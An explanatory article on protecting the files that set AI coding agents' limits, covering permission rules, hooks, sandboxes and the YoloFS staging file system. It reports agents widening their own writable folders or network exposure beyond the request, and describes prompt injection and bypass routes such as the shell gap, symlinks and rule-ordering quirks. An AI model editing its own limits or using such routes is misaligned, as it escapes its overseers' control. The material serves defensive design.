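# Access control for the files that govern AI agents: checked file operations, write filters and human approval

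## Agents, their file access and the files that set their limits

Language-model agents are programs that carry out a task by reading files, running commands and writing files, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Some of the files an agent can reach set its own limits, including the commands it may run, the folders it may write to and the standing instructions it starts with. Access control for these files means deciding whether the agent may make a change before the change takes effect. The usual measures are a check on every file operation, a filter that detects writes to these files, and a requirement that a person approve the change. Computer security researchers had developed the underlying ideas by the mid-1970s. They are harder to apply to agents, because an agent usually works under its user's own account, takes instructions in ordinary language and often has more than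 one way to reach a file.

### From a request to a changed file

A language model takes in and produces text, but it cannot open a file. To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a second program, the harness, which can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the following cycle. The user starts the agent in a project folder and describes a task. The harness passes the description to the model, along with a list of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as replacing a line in a named file. The harness may ask the user for approval before it carries out the action. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next tool call. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session, until the task ends or the user stops it.

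The model only makes requests, and the harness and operating system determine whether a request becomes a change on disk. A local agent, which runs on the user's own machine, normally has the user's privileges. Operating systems mostly grant file access by user account, so they treat the agent's writes as the user's. Unless something else blocks it, the agent can change any file the user can, including the harness's own settings, which are often plain text files in the user's home folder or in the project.

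An agent can reach a file through built-in file tools or through the shell tool. The built-in tools read, write, edit and search files. Their code is part of the harness, so the harness has the exact path before the operation runs and can mediate it, which means passing it through a check that can allow, refuse or hold it. The shell tool passes a line of text to the computer's command interpreter, which starts other programs, and those programs open files themselves. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, the command that compiles a Rust project, on code with a malicious dependency. During compilation, the dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key (a login credential) and alters the user's shell configuration. An approval prompt for this would show only the build command, which looks harmless.

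The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on the coding agent Claude Code that a control on either the built-in file tools or the shell does not automatically cover the other, although both can reach the same files. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent's file rules cover the built-in file tools, the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, and the targets of shell redirections. They do not cover, for example, a Python script that opens a file itself. Removing the shell would close this gap but severely limit agents, which use it to run tests, builds and version control. Zhong and colleagues note that some recent designs instead give the agent only a shell.

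### Governance-critical files

There is no standard term for the files that set an agent's limits. *Governance-critical file* is a working label for any file whose content determines what an agent may do, who may instruct it or what rules it follows. The closest product equivalent is the list of "protected paths" that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, which includes several of the examples below.

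- Permission settings. Claude Code's `.claude/settings.json` holds allow, ask and deny rules, which the harness compares with each tool call. In a worked example from UT Austin, the file lets the agent run `git status` freely, holds `git push` until a person agrees, and blocks reading of the folder where SSH keys live. One more line adds a notes folder to the area the agent can reach, so an edit of a single line is enough to widen that area.
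- Start-up instruction files. `CLAUDE.md` holds standing guidance for the model. Anthropic is explicit that such text shapes what the model tries to do and has no effect on what the harness allows.
- Hooks. These are commands that the harness runs at set points in its own operation. In Claude Code a `PreToolUse` hook runs before the permission prompt and can refuse the tool call, force a prompt or skip the prompt. Whoever edits a hook can therefore remove a check, or have a program of their choice run.
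- Tool-server configuration. `.mcp.json` lists servers that supply the agent with extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.
- Repository hooks and build workflows. `.pre-commit-config.yaml` names checks that run when a developer records a change in the version-control system Git. `gradle-wrapper.properties` determines which copy of the Gradle build program a project downloads and runs. Neither file configures the agent, but both decide what code will run later, outside the agent's session.
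- Deny lists. In Dispach, the agent runtime that Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, examined, a field called `tools.policy.deny` holds the command deny list. Deleting an entry lifts the ban.

Dispach describes the whole agent in a single file, and the deny list is one field in it. Hossain and Mahmud divide the fields into three classes. Capability fields cover what the agent may do, including its enabled tools, schedules and model settings. Scope fields cover where it may act and who may reach it, such as the writable folders and the list of people allowed to send it messages. Gate fields, which include the deny list, control the enforcement itself. Their rule lets the agent change only capability fields. A lock on the whole file could not enforce that rule, because it would either freeze the schedules along with the deny list or leave both open.

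The category of files that govern agents has no clear outer boundary. Anthropic's list includes shell start-up files such as `.bashrc`, the settings folders of two code editors, and the configuration of a text-search utility. Some program will later read each of these files and act on its contents. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports in which agents changed an editor's security settings, and they blame harness policies that allow all writes inside the project folder.

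Unlike an ordinary bad write, a bad write to a governance-critical file affects more than the file itself. It lasts into later sessions and changes what later checks permit. When a user of Claude Code approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` that applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. An agent that added the same line itself would gain the same standing permission without anyone's approval. The effect can also be delayed. In the version of Dispach that Hossain and Mahmud measured, a changed setting took effect only at the next start, so anyone watching the session would have seen the agent behave just as before.

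Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by asking whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one must check O'Hara's current permissions, then whether he can change the record of who may use the file, then whether he can change who may alter that record, and so on. An agent that can write to its own settings file can change the record of its own permissions, so its current permissions are a poor guide to what it will be able to do later.

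### How harmful writes arise

Mistakes are the most common cause of file misuse by agents, at least among published complaints. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that a wrong action by the model was a cause in 130. The model pursued the wrong goal, went beyond the scope of the task or used a tool incorrectly. In one case, an agent installing a tool server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost every server configuration and access token in it. In 56 reports, some of which are also among the 130, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In half of those, the instruction had dropped out of the model's input when the harness condensed a long session, a problem that a better model alone would not fix. These counts cover all kinds of file misuse and only the cases people chose to post, so they don't show how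 often agents damage their own settings.

An agent can also make a harmful write by doing what the user asked. Hossain and Mahmud began their work after a user asked an agent to create a file in the user's home folder, where the agent lacked permission to write. The agent added the home folder to its own list of writable locations, which the user had not asked for, and then created the file. That incident did not recur in the later experiment, but similar ones occurred. One request was to make the agent's programming interface reachable from a laptop on the same wifi, with permission to change settings. In most runs without a safeguard, a model opened the interface to the local network by rewriting the field that sets its address. Hossain and Mahmud class such writes as compliance rather than initiative, because widening the limit was the shortest way to the outcome the user wanted. Better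 instruction-following would not obviously prevent these writes, since the model was already following an instruction.

The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in content that the agent will read, such as a project file, a web page or a bug report, and the model treats it as part of its orders. Zhong and colleagues count 21 reports of this, including attacks that leaked secrets or gave the attacker lasting access to the machine. Governance-critical files are a natural target. Hossain and Mahmud give the example of the list of people allowed to message an agent. If the agent can add to that list, an instruction in a message it reads could lead it to do so. Dispach's configuration tool has no way to check whether a request originated with the owner or a stranger.

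All of these can leave the same trace, a changed line in a file, and the motive is hard to reconstruct even afterwards. Checking the write itself is therefore easier than determining why the model wanted the change, and security engineers have been designing such checks for half a century.

### The reference monitor and three design principles

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. Existing defences kept outsiders out, but the panel worried about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, whether or not anyone means harm.

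The panel built its plan on the reference monitor. This is the idea that every attempt by any program to use a file, a device or another program goes through a check against a list of authorised uses. One can picture the list as a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts the idea into practice:

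- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system did much of its work with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

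An agent harness can fail the same tests. Its file rules are not always invoked if the shell can bypass them, and its settings file is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit it. It can also fail on size, since some of the shell-command filters that Zhong and colleagues surveyed run to several thousand lines of code. The panel also recognised that the record of permissions needs as much protection as the checking code. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, warned that an attacker might directly target the file listing a system's authorised users. Anderson also expected the programs that maintain the permissions to be inside the protected core of the system, alongside the check.

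Saltzer and Schroeder later drew up eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three of them matter most for governance-critical files.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. They were also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority behind it may have changed since. A saved "don't ask again" carries a similar risk, because a person's decision about one command can still apply months later.

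Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the rights its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident. A local agent that runs with its owner's full privileges violates this principle. Even when its task is to correct a spelling mistake in one document, it can rewrite every file its owner can, including the files that contain its own rules.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any access that has not been explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited the idea to E. Glaser, argued that a mistake in a list of permissions is noticed because someone cannot do their work and complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access without anyone noticing. A deny list is a list of prohibitions, so an agent can access anything the list's author forgot to include unless another check stops it. Under a related rule, called failing closed, the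 system refuses an action when the check itself errs, times out or gets no answer.

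## Checks inside the agent program: file tools and command rules

The reference monitor idea is easier to apply to a harness's built-in file tools than to shell commands. Anthropic documents the checks on Claude Code's file tools in enough detail to follow one write from the model's request to the disk.

### From a path to a file

Suppose the model outputs a tool call to edit `docs/guide.md`. The path is only text, so the harness has to work out which file it refers to. It joins a relative path to the session's working folder, removes any `..` (which means "one folder up") and follows symbolic links, which are file system entries that redirect to another path.

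A file tool can catch links that lead outside the permitted folder by resolving both the folder and the requested path to their real locations before comparing them. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* give the example of an agent that may use files only inside `/repo` and requests `/repo/exports/latest`. A text comparison would accept the request because the path starts with `/repo`, but `latest` is a link to `/private/payroll`.

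Capitalisation causes similar trouble because some file systems treat `Settings.json` and `settings.json` as the same file. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include two such vulnerabilities in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's protection for its configuration files did not handle differences in capitalisation correctly, so a prompt injection could overwrite a protected file.

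Claude Code's file tools refuse an operation if the harness can't determine where the path leads, such as when two links point at each other. This is an example of failing closed.

### The order of the rules

The harness also has to decide what to do with the call. Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code sets out six steps:

1. Hooks run. A hook can refuse the call, but if it approves the call, steps 2 and 3 still apply.
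2. If a deny rule matches, Claude Code refuses the call, whatever the permission mode.
3. If an ask rule matches, the call waits for a decision. In an interactive session the user makes it. In a custom agent the call goes to a callback, a function that the developer has written to answer such requests.
4. The permission mode may settle the call. One mode approves most file edits inside the working folder, and another approves nearly everything.
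5. If an allow rule matches, the call runs.
6. Any call that is still undecided goes to the user or the callback. If nothing is there to approve it, Claude Code refuses it.

When rules conflict, this order decides the outcome, regardless of how specific each rule is. A narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule.

The callback comes late in the sequence, so it never runs for calls that a permission mode or an allow rule has already approved. A check for settings files placed in the callback will therefore miss every write that an earlier step has let through. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a hook, which runs for those calls too. Anderson required that a check always be invoked, and a developer who puts it in the callback can easily break that requirement by accident.

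### Three rules and four requests

Take a project whose settings contain these rules:

- deny `Edit(/.claude/**)`, which covers the folder with Claude Code's project settings
- ask `Edit(/docs/release/**)`
- allow `Edit(/docs/**)`

With no hooks, and in the mode that asks before edits, four requests would go as follows.

| Requested file | Matching rules | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|---|
| `docs/guide.md` | allow | Makes the edit |
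| `docs/release/notes.md` | ask and allow | Waits for the user |
| `.claude/settings.json` | deny | Refuses |
| `docs/options.json`, a link to `.claude/settings.json` | deny, through the link's target | Refuses |

The release notes also match the allow rule, but Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules. For the link, it checks the rules against both the link's path and the target's path. An allow rule applies only if both paths match, while a deny rule applies if either does. Claude Code therefore refuses the edit because of the target, even though the link has a harmless name in `docs`.

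As a second defence, Claude Code's editing tools won't write to a path that is itself a link, and they direct the model to the target's own path, which the deny rule covers. This doesn't cover a link higher up in the path, such as a linked folder, so protection there depends on comparing both paths.

Claude Code matches folder names more broadly in deny rules than in allow rules. For example, a deny rule for `secrets/**` covers every folder named `secrets` at any depth below the current folder, but an allow rule with the same pattern covers only the `secrets` folder directly inside the current one.

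*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that the open-source agent OpenCode instead applies the last matching rule. OpenCode reads its built-in defaults first, then the user's configuration, then the current session's rules. With the three rules above in the order listed, the allow rule would come last, so the edit to the release notes would run without a prompt. This makes exceptions easy to write, but a broad rule added late can unintentionally cancel an earlier restriction.

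Rules also have to hold against the other parts of the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that no later layer may turn a refusal or an ask rule into an approval. Its examples of failures include a hook whose approval overrides a deny rule and an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny. Claude Code follows this principle for hooks but makes an exception for mods, which are installable extensions that can answer permission checks. According to Anthropic, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has organisation-managed settings or the user has logged in with a Team or Enterprise account. An organisation can change this behaviour even in those cases.

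A rule can also fail because it matches nothing or matches the wrong folder. Claude Code checks file writes against `Edit` rules, so it accepts a rule written as `Write(docs/**)` but the rule has no effect. In a user's personal settings, a path with a leading slash starts at `~/.claude`, not at the root of the disk, so a deny rule for `/secrets/**` leaves the project's own `secrets` folder open. Ordinary work would not reveal this mistake, which is the danger Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions.

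A simple way to find such errors is to try the forbidden action. In a UT Austin exercise, students ask OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write a file outside its permitted folders, decline the approval prompt and confirm that no file has appeared.

### Between the check and the write

A check is valid only for the state of the disk when it runs. Suppose the harness approves an edit to `docs/guide.md`, but before it writes, another program replaces the `docs` folder with a link to another folder. The write then goes to a file the harness never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

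The gap between checking a path and opening the file is tiny when the two steps are consecutive lines of code, but it can grow to minutes or hours when a person has to approve the edit. Programs that the agent started earlier may still be running during that time and could change where the path leads. When Claude Code opens the approved file, it therefore confirms that the path still leads to the location it checked.

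The content of a file can also change after an agent reads it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, describes the general pattern, in which an agent validates a file or web page, the file or page changes, and the agent acts on its old copy. A bug report in Zhong and colleagues' collection describes a similar problem with a settings file in Google's Gemini CLI. The program kept a copy of its settings from start-up and, when the model setting changed, wrote that copy back to disk, overwriting any edits the user had made since. A restriction the user had just added would have disappeared. The harness wrote the file without a tool call from the model, so permission rules on tool calls would not have stopped it.

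*Mind the Gap* (2025) addresses the gaps between one tool call and the next. Its method first lists every ordered pair of tools an agent has and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to identify which pairs could form a check followed by a vulnerable use. While the agent runs, a monitor replaces any of these pairs it detects with a single fused tool, which leaves no time between the two calls. A fused tool for settings files might compare the file with the version a person approved and write the change in the same operation.

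It is unclear how often such gaps harm files. The review found only two papers on the subject, *Mind the Gap* and a follow-up on agents that operate web browsers.

### Rules on the text of a command

When the model uses the shell tool, the harness must check the command line before the shell runs it. Claude Code first splits the line into individual commands, including any nested inside others. It runs the line without prompting the user only if every command is approved, and a deny rule that matches any one of them blocks the whole line. If it can't fully parse a command, or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it prompts the user.

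According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, much of the difficulty is that the harness has to interpret a command exactly as the shell will, and shell syntax is intricate. *Harness Engineering* describes how OpenCode runs every command through a syntax parser, works out the file paths in commands that handle files, and asks about any path outside the project.

But even a perfect reading of a command's text may not reveal all its effects on files, as the `cargo build` example showed. Zhong and colleagues point out that different commands can have the same effect, and one program can have different effects depending on its arguments and environment.

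Command rules therefore narrow the gap between the file tools and the shell but don't close it. Anthropic says in its documentation that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". UT Austin's slides describe such rules as guardrails against accidents.

They can still be useful for that purpose. The slides show the instructor's own settings, which allow every shell command except about 20 well-known disastrous ones, such as erasing the whole disk. The instructor advises students not to start this way, and says the real protection comes from the habits of keeping everything important saved in a remote repository and reviewing the agent's changes. These habits suit ordinary project files, where a bad edit can wait for review, but are less suited to a settings file, because a changed rule may take effect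 before anyone looks at it.

Text rules also stop legitimate work. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that used them to keep a coding agent away from part of the group's code. The group searched its session transcripts for the harness's refusal message and found 64 refused shell commands in seven weeks of ordinary work during June and July 2026. In 54 of the 64, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one of them contained a guarded term. The harness refused the whole line, including the commands that broke no rule. Most of these lines either copied files from another machine or rebuilt the program. The figures give only a rough idea of how often such rules interrupt work, because they come from one group with one set of rules and count each retry separately.

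Saved approvals have the same mismatch between text and effect. Zhong and colleagues show an example in which Codex, to replace one word in a file, wrapped the edit in a short script with error handling, then offered to stop asking about the editing command it had used. Accepting would approve other in-place edits with that command, although the user had seen only one. A rule for the full script would be of little use, because the same script is unlikely to come up again.

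OpenCode tries an intermediate approach. It uses a dictionary of about 130 commands that sets how many words of each command a saved approval must include, so an approval for `git commit` doesn't cover other Git commands. But the dictionary can't specify which files an approved command will change.

### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues, who also built YoloFS, a file system for agents, provide the largest body of evidence here on how these checks fail in practice. Their 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

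The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Among the incidents and exploits, 44% involved a bad write, 39% a deletion and 17% a leaked secret.

To label the causes, the researchers analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An agent then applied the definitions to all 290 reports, so its labels could be compared with the manual ones for the first 100. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions as they went. They call this cross-validation but do not report how often the agent and the humans agreed, so small differences between the counts deserve little weight.

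| Cause | Reports | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Any harness failure | 218 | The harness contributed to the misuse |
| Guardrail failure | 147 | A check or limit did not work as needed |
| Shell gap | 77 | Rules on the built-in tools did not apply to a shell command |
| Effect-blind filter | 52 | A filter judged a command's text and missed its effect |
| Ill-fitting sandbox | 41 | Operating-system limits blocked legitimate work or left important files exposed |
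| Rigid policy | 130 | Fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task |

The shell gap, the effect-blind filter and the ill-fitting sandbox are all kinds of guardrail failure. Their counts add up to more than 147 because one report can have several causes. About half of all the reports involve a guardrail failure, most commonly the shell gap.

The harness contributed to 218 reports and the model to 168, but people use GitHub to report product faults, so these counts are weak evidence that the harness causes more problems than the model.

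Several reports describe damage to files that govern agents. In one, an agent, Cline, corrupted and then deleted a settings file while installing a tool server. Path rules would have helped little. Installing a server means adding an entry to that file, so a deny rule would have blocked the task, while an allow rule would have let the corrupting write through. An ask rule would have worked only if the user had spotted the error in the proposed change. In another report, a model wrote malformed patterns into Claude Code's `settings.json` and damaged the permission configuration. In a third, Claude Code's own code corrupted the file of saved permissions while recording a new approval, and the user lost all the saved permissions.

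The reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per session, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. They can't be used to tell which product is safest, because a harness with more users will attract more complaints. Successful checks are mostly missing, since few people post about a write that the harness correctly refused. Many harms are missing too, because no one noticed them. Some of the faults will have been fixed, as the reports span two years of rapid changes to these products.

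Session logs could fill part of the gap. The research group that reported 64 refusals counted them in its own transcripts, and applying the same method to many users' logs would show how often rules stop an agent. It would still miss the writes that matter most here, because a program that changes a settings file without triggering a rule produces no refusal.

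## Enforcement by the operating system and the file system

To write to a local file, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel (the core of the operating system), which carries out the request or refuses it. This applies to every program, including a build script that gets past the harness's rules, so a check in the kernel can stop writes that the harness never examined.

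### Inside and outside the agent's process

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the kernel keeps separate from the memory of other processes. All the code in a process shares that memory. Many agent frameworks are software libraries, so the agent's tools and the policy check often run in the same process. If the check keeps its deny list in a variable, any other code in the process, such as a tool from an untrustworthy package, could change the variable or replace the function that reads it. The check would then fail Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof, even though no file had changed.

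Microsoft (2026) says the policy checks in its Agent Governance Toolkit work "in the same process" as the agent. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *AgentKernel* that such checks can inspect a tool's parameters but can't control what a program started by the tool does next. They are promoting a rival design, but Microsoft also recommends an outside limit for high-security uses. It advises running each agent, together with its policy checks, in its own container, a packaged environment with a separate file system. The container protects the rest of the machine but doesn't protect the checks from the agent's code, because both are inside it.

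mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes another arrangement, in which the policy engine runs in a second container beside the agent's. The agent's code can't reach the engine's memory there. But the engine can judge only the requests it receives, so something else must prevent the agent from acting without asking it.

In a coding agent, each shell command normally runs as a separate process, so it can't directly overwrite the harness's memory. It can still edit the files from which the harness loads its rules, because it runs under the same user account as the harness. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which tested three command-line agents, reports related failures: a boundary that held for one tool did not hold for another, and a resumed session accepted a forged record. It concludes that a real defence needs a reference monitor outside the model.

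### Accounts, mounts, path rules and containers

The oldest outside check is a separate user account for the agent. Every file on Linux or macOS has an owner and a set of permissions, which the kernel checks against the account of the process requesting access. If an administrator owns a policy file and the agent's account can only read it, the kernel blocks the agent's writes, whether they come from a file tool, a shell command or a build script.

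Marking the file read-only is not enough if the agent's account owns it, because an owner can change the permissions back. An account that can write to the folder can also usually replace a read-only file there with a new one of the same name. The administrator therefore needs to control both the file and its folder. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, assume a separate account for backups and monitoring programs for the same reason. Using separate accounts requires almost no extra computation, but the user has to share project files between them and switch accounts to change a rule.

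Coding agents more often run under the user's account and restrict what their commands can reach. On Linux, many use Bubblewrap, a program that starts a command in a mount namespace (a private view of the file system). According to *Harness Engineering*, Codex uses Bubblewrap to make the whole file system read-only and then restores write access to the folders the agent may change.

The same method can keep a subfolder read-only inside a writable folder. For a project in `/home/ana/project`, the harness would set up three layers in order:

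1. the whole file system, read-only
2. `/home/ana/project`, writable
3. `/home/ana/project/.git`, read-only

Each layer overrides the earlier ones at its location, so a command can edit the project's source code but can't change the hooks in `.git` or the shell configuration in the home folder. Another read-only layer could protect the agent's settings folder.

The code editor Zed provides this kind of protection for its built-in agent. According to Zed's *Sandboxing* guide, the agent's sandboxed commands can read Git's metadata but can't write to it, even if the user approves writes everywhere else. On Linux, however, Zed sets the restrictions when it creates the sandbox, so if the project has no `.git` folder then, the agent could create one and control its contents. A settings folder that doesn't exist yet poses the same problem.

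macOS has a built-in mechanism, Seatbelt, in which the kernel applies a profile of allow and deny rules to a process and any programs it starts. One rule can allow writes to a project while another denies writes to a subfolder. Zed's profile also restricts access to system services, because some of them can start programs outside the sandbox.

Linux has a comparable mechanism, Landlock, which lets a program restrict its own file access without an administrator's help. A running process can add restrictions but can't remove them, so an agent can't loosen its own limits. Zhong and colleagues note that a user must therefore restart the process to allow access to another folder.

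Enforcement by the operating system need not slow programs much. *Sandlock* (2026) combines Landlock with a filter on system calls and reports a start-up delay of about 5 milliseconds. In its developers' preliminary tests, the Redis database ran about as fast as it did without a sandbox.

In *ActPlane* (2026), a privileged process loads the kernel's enforcement engine and the main policy before the agent starts, and the agent cannot write to either. The agent can add its own rules later, but an attacker who took control of it could weaken only those rules. The restrictions also cover programs that the agent's commands start.

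A container can go further than read-only access by leaving a policy file out of the agent's file system, so the agent can't read or change it. But the user has to install the necessary tools inside the container and decide which folders to share with it. In Docker, a widely used container system, the user has to recreate the container to change which folders are shared.

*Harness Engineering* found that the built-in sandboxes it examined took several thousand lines of code. The developers of the Pi agent decided against a partial sandbox inside the agent's process because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

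### What a sandbox blocks and what it leaves open

A sandbox can stop shell commands from bypassing the rules on file tools, but it may not cover the harness's other tools. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* guide, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in file tools still rely on permission rules. Claude Code also adds the paths in `Edit` deny rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so while the sandbox is on, a deny rule for `.claude` also prevents a Python script run from the shell from changing files there.

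Ask rules don't carry over in the same way. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if they change a file that the editing tool would have asked about. A shell command could therefore change the release notes from the earlier example without approval. A user who needs a firm limit has to use a deny rule.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues describe cases where a sandbox stopped test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Anthropic lists Docker and the file-watching program Watchman as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude Code may propose running it again outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like this lead some users to turn the sandbox off.

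A command approved to run outside the sandbox can use everything its user can reach, even if it only needs to write to one cache folder. OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide says users can instead add a writable folder to the sandbox's boundary, and Zed can ask for access to a specific path. The files that store these exceptions also need protection. Zed saves permanent approvals in `settings.json`, so that file helps determine what the sandbox allows in later sessions.

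A sandbox can also fail to start. Anthropic says that Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless someone has changed a setting to block them. On Linux, Zed may also continue without a sandbox if Bubblewrap is missing or can't run. A user who relies on the sandbox to protect a policy file could therefore lose that protection after moving to another machine.

The second standing problem is that a sandbox doesn't protect files the agent is allowed to write. An agent confined to a project can still delete the project's source code or change an editor configuration stored there. It can also write something that a program outside the sandbox will run later. In Zed's example, the agent changes a `Makefile`, a list of build instructions, and the user later runs it in an ordinary terminal. A language server, the program that analyses code for an editor, may also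 run project code without the user starting a build.

The harmful action can therefore happen after the sandboxed command has finished. Making the `Makefile` read-only would prevent this but also stop the agent from doing legitimate work on the build. Zed advises users to review changes before committing them to Git and to disable language servers that run code from the project.

### YoloFS: holding changes for review

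A conventional sandbox has to allow or refuse a write immediately. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a security monitor for agents, argues that this is often too early. Whether a write is authorised can depend on what prompted it and what the user intended, and a monitor can't reliably determine either. The *Kairos* monitor can therefore also hold a write, applying it to a copy that only the agent can see. The agent continues working while the real file stays unchanged.

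YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, does this for every file change an agent's commands make. It runs in the Linux kernel and covers the whole disk. Each command starts with YoloFS as its root directory, so the command has no separate route to the files underneath.

When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a store and writes the changes to the copy. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS marks its path as absent. If the command renames a file, YoloFS records the new path without copying the contents. Later commands run as if these changes had been made on disk.

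After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files have changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them. The agent can't commit its own changes to disk. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them.

Git also lets users review and undo changes, but it doesn't track files outside the repository or those the user has set to be ignored. It stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to delete.

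Staging can't undo the reading of a secret. YoloFS therefore also assigns each path one of five policies:

| Policy | Reading and running files | Changing files |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Allowed | Allowed, but staged |
| `write-ask` | Allowed | Asks the user |
| `read-only` | Allowed | Refused |
| `ask` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |

A path inherits the policy of its nearest parent folder unless it has its own. A user could set a project to `allow` and its `.claude` subfolder to `read-only`. The more specific rule overrides the broader one, unlike in Claude Code's permission rules.

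When a policy requires the user's decision, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can also save a rule for that path, and the rule takes effect at the next access.

YoloFS accepts rule changes only from the user. The kernel identifies the agent's processes by their root file system, which is YoloFS, and rejects any attempt by them to change a rule, answer a permission request or commit a change. This check doesn't depend on what the model has read or how its command is worded.

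YoloFS depends on files that also need protection. It saves its rules in a project configuration file. If an agent's command edited that file, YoloFS would stage the edit, but the user might commit it by mistake. With Claude Code, a hook sends commands through YoloFS, so anyone who can change the hook can remove the protection.

YoloFS slowed performance only slightly in its developers' tests. It read and wrote a large file at nearly the same speed as Ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a test based on real development work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. Its kernel code has about 2,700 lines, which makes it easier to inspect than a large harness, although it still depends on the much larger Linux kernel.

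### How YoloFS performed

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice and undo unexpected damage. They designed 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter or a build, also deleted or overwrote files. Some commands were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose source code the agent couldn't see. They ran Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and tested three other agents without YoloFS.

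Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user before continuing in the other. Codex's sandbox blocked the command in all 11, and Codex then asked to run it outside the sandbox. The researchers didn't count that as a success, because the request showed the command but not its hidden effects.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the earlier files in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one task, it saw that a supposed formatter had deleted documentation, went back to the previous snapshot and examined the script. In the other 3 tasks, it accepted the changes, but the changes remained staged and the original files were intact.

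Two of the three changes Claude accepted were to configuration files. In one task, an installation script replaced `config.json` and a file of environment settings with production defaults. In the other, a repair program reset two configuration files. Claude judged both changes to be a normal part of the task. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an agent reviewing its own changes may miss a harmful settings edit that looks relevant to its work, leaving the user to catch it.

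Nobody reviewed the staged changes as part of the experiment, so the tests did not measure whether users would notice unexpected effects. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, a size the researchers chose to make such effects easier to notice. A deleted file would be harder to spot among thousands of legitimate changes, and another model might detect more or fewer unexpected effects.

The second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. It measured how many tasks each agent completed and how often the agent needed a user's decision to continue.

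| Setup | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of interruptions for Claude Code without reducing its success rate. But Codex needed equally few decisions with its own sandbox, so Zhong and colleagues' results don't show that staging is necessary to reduce prompts. A clearer advantage of staging is that the user can reject the changes afterwards.

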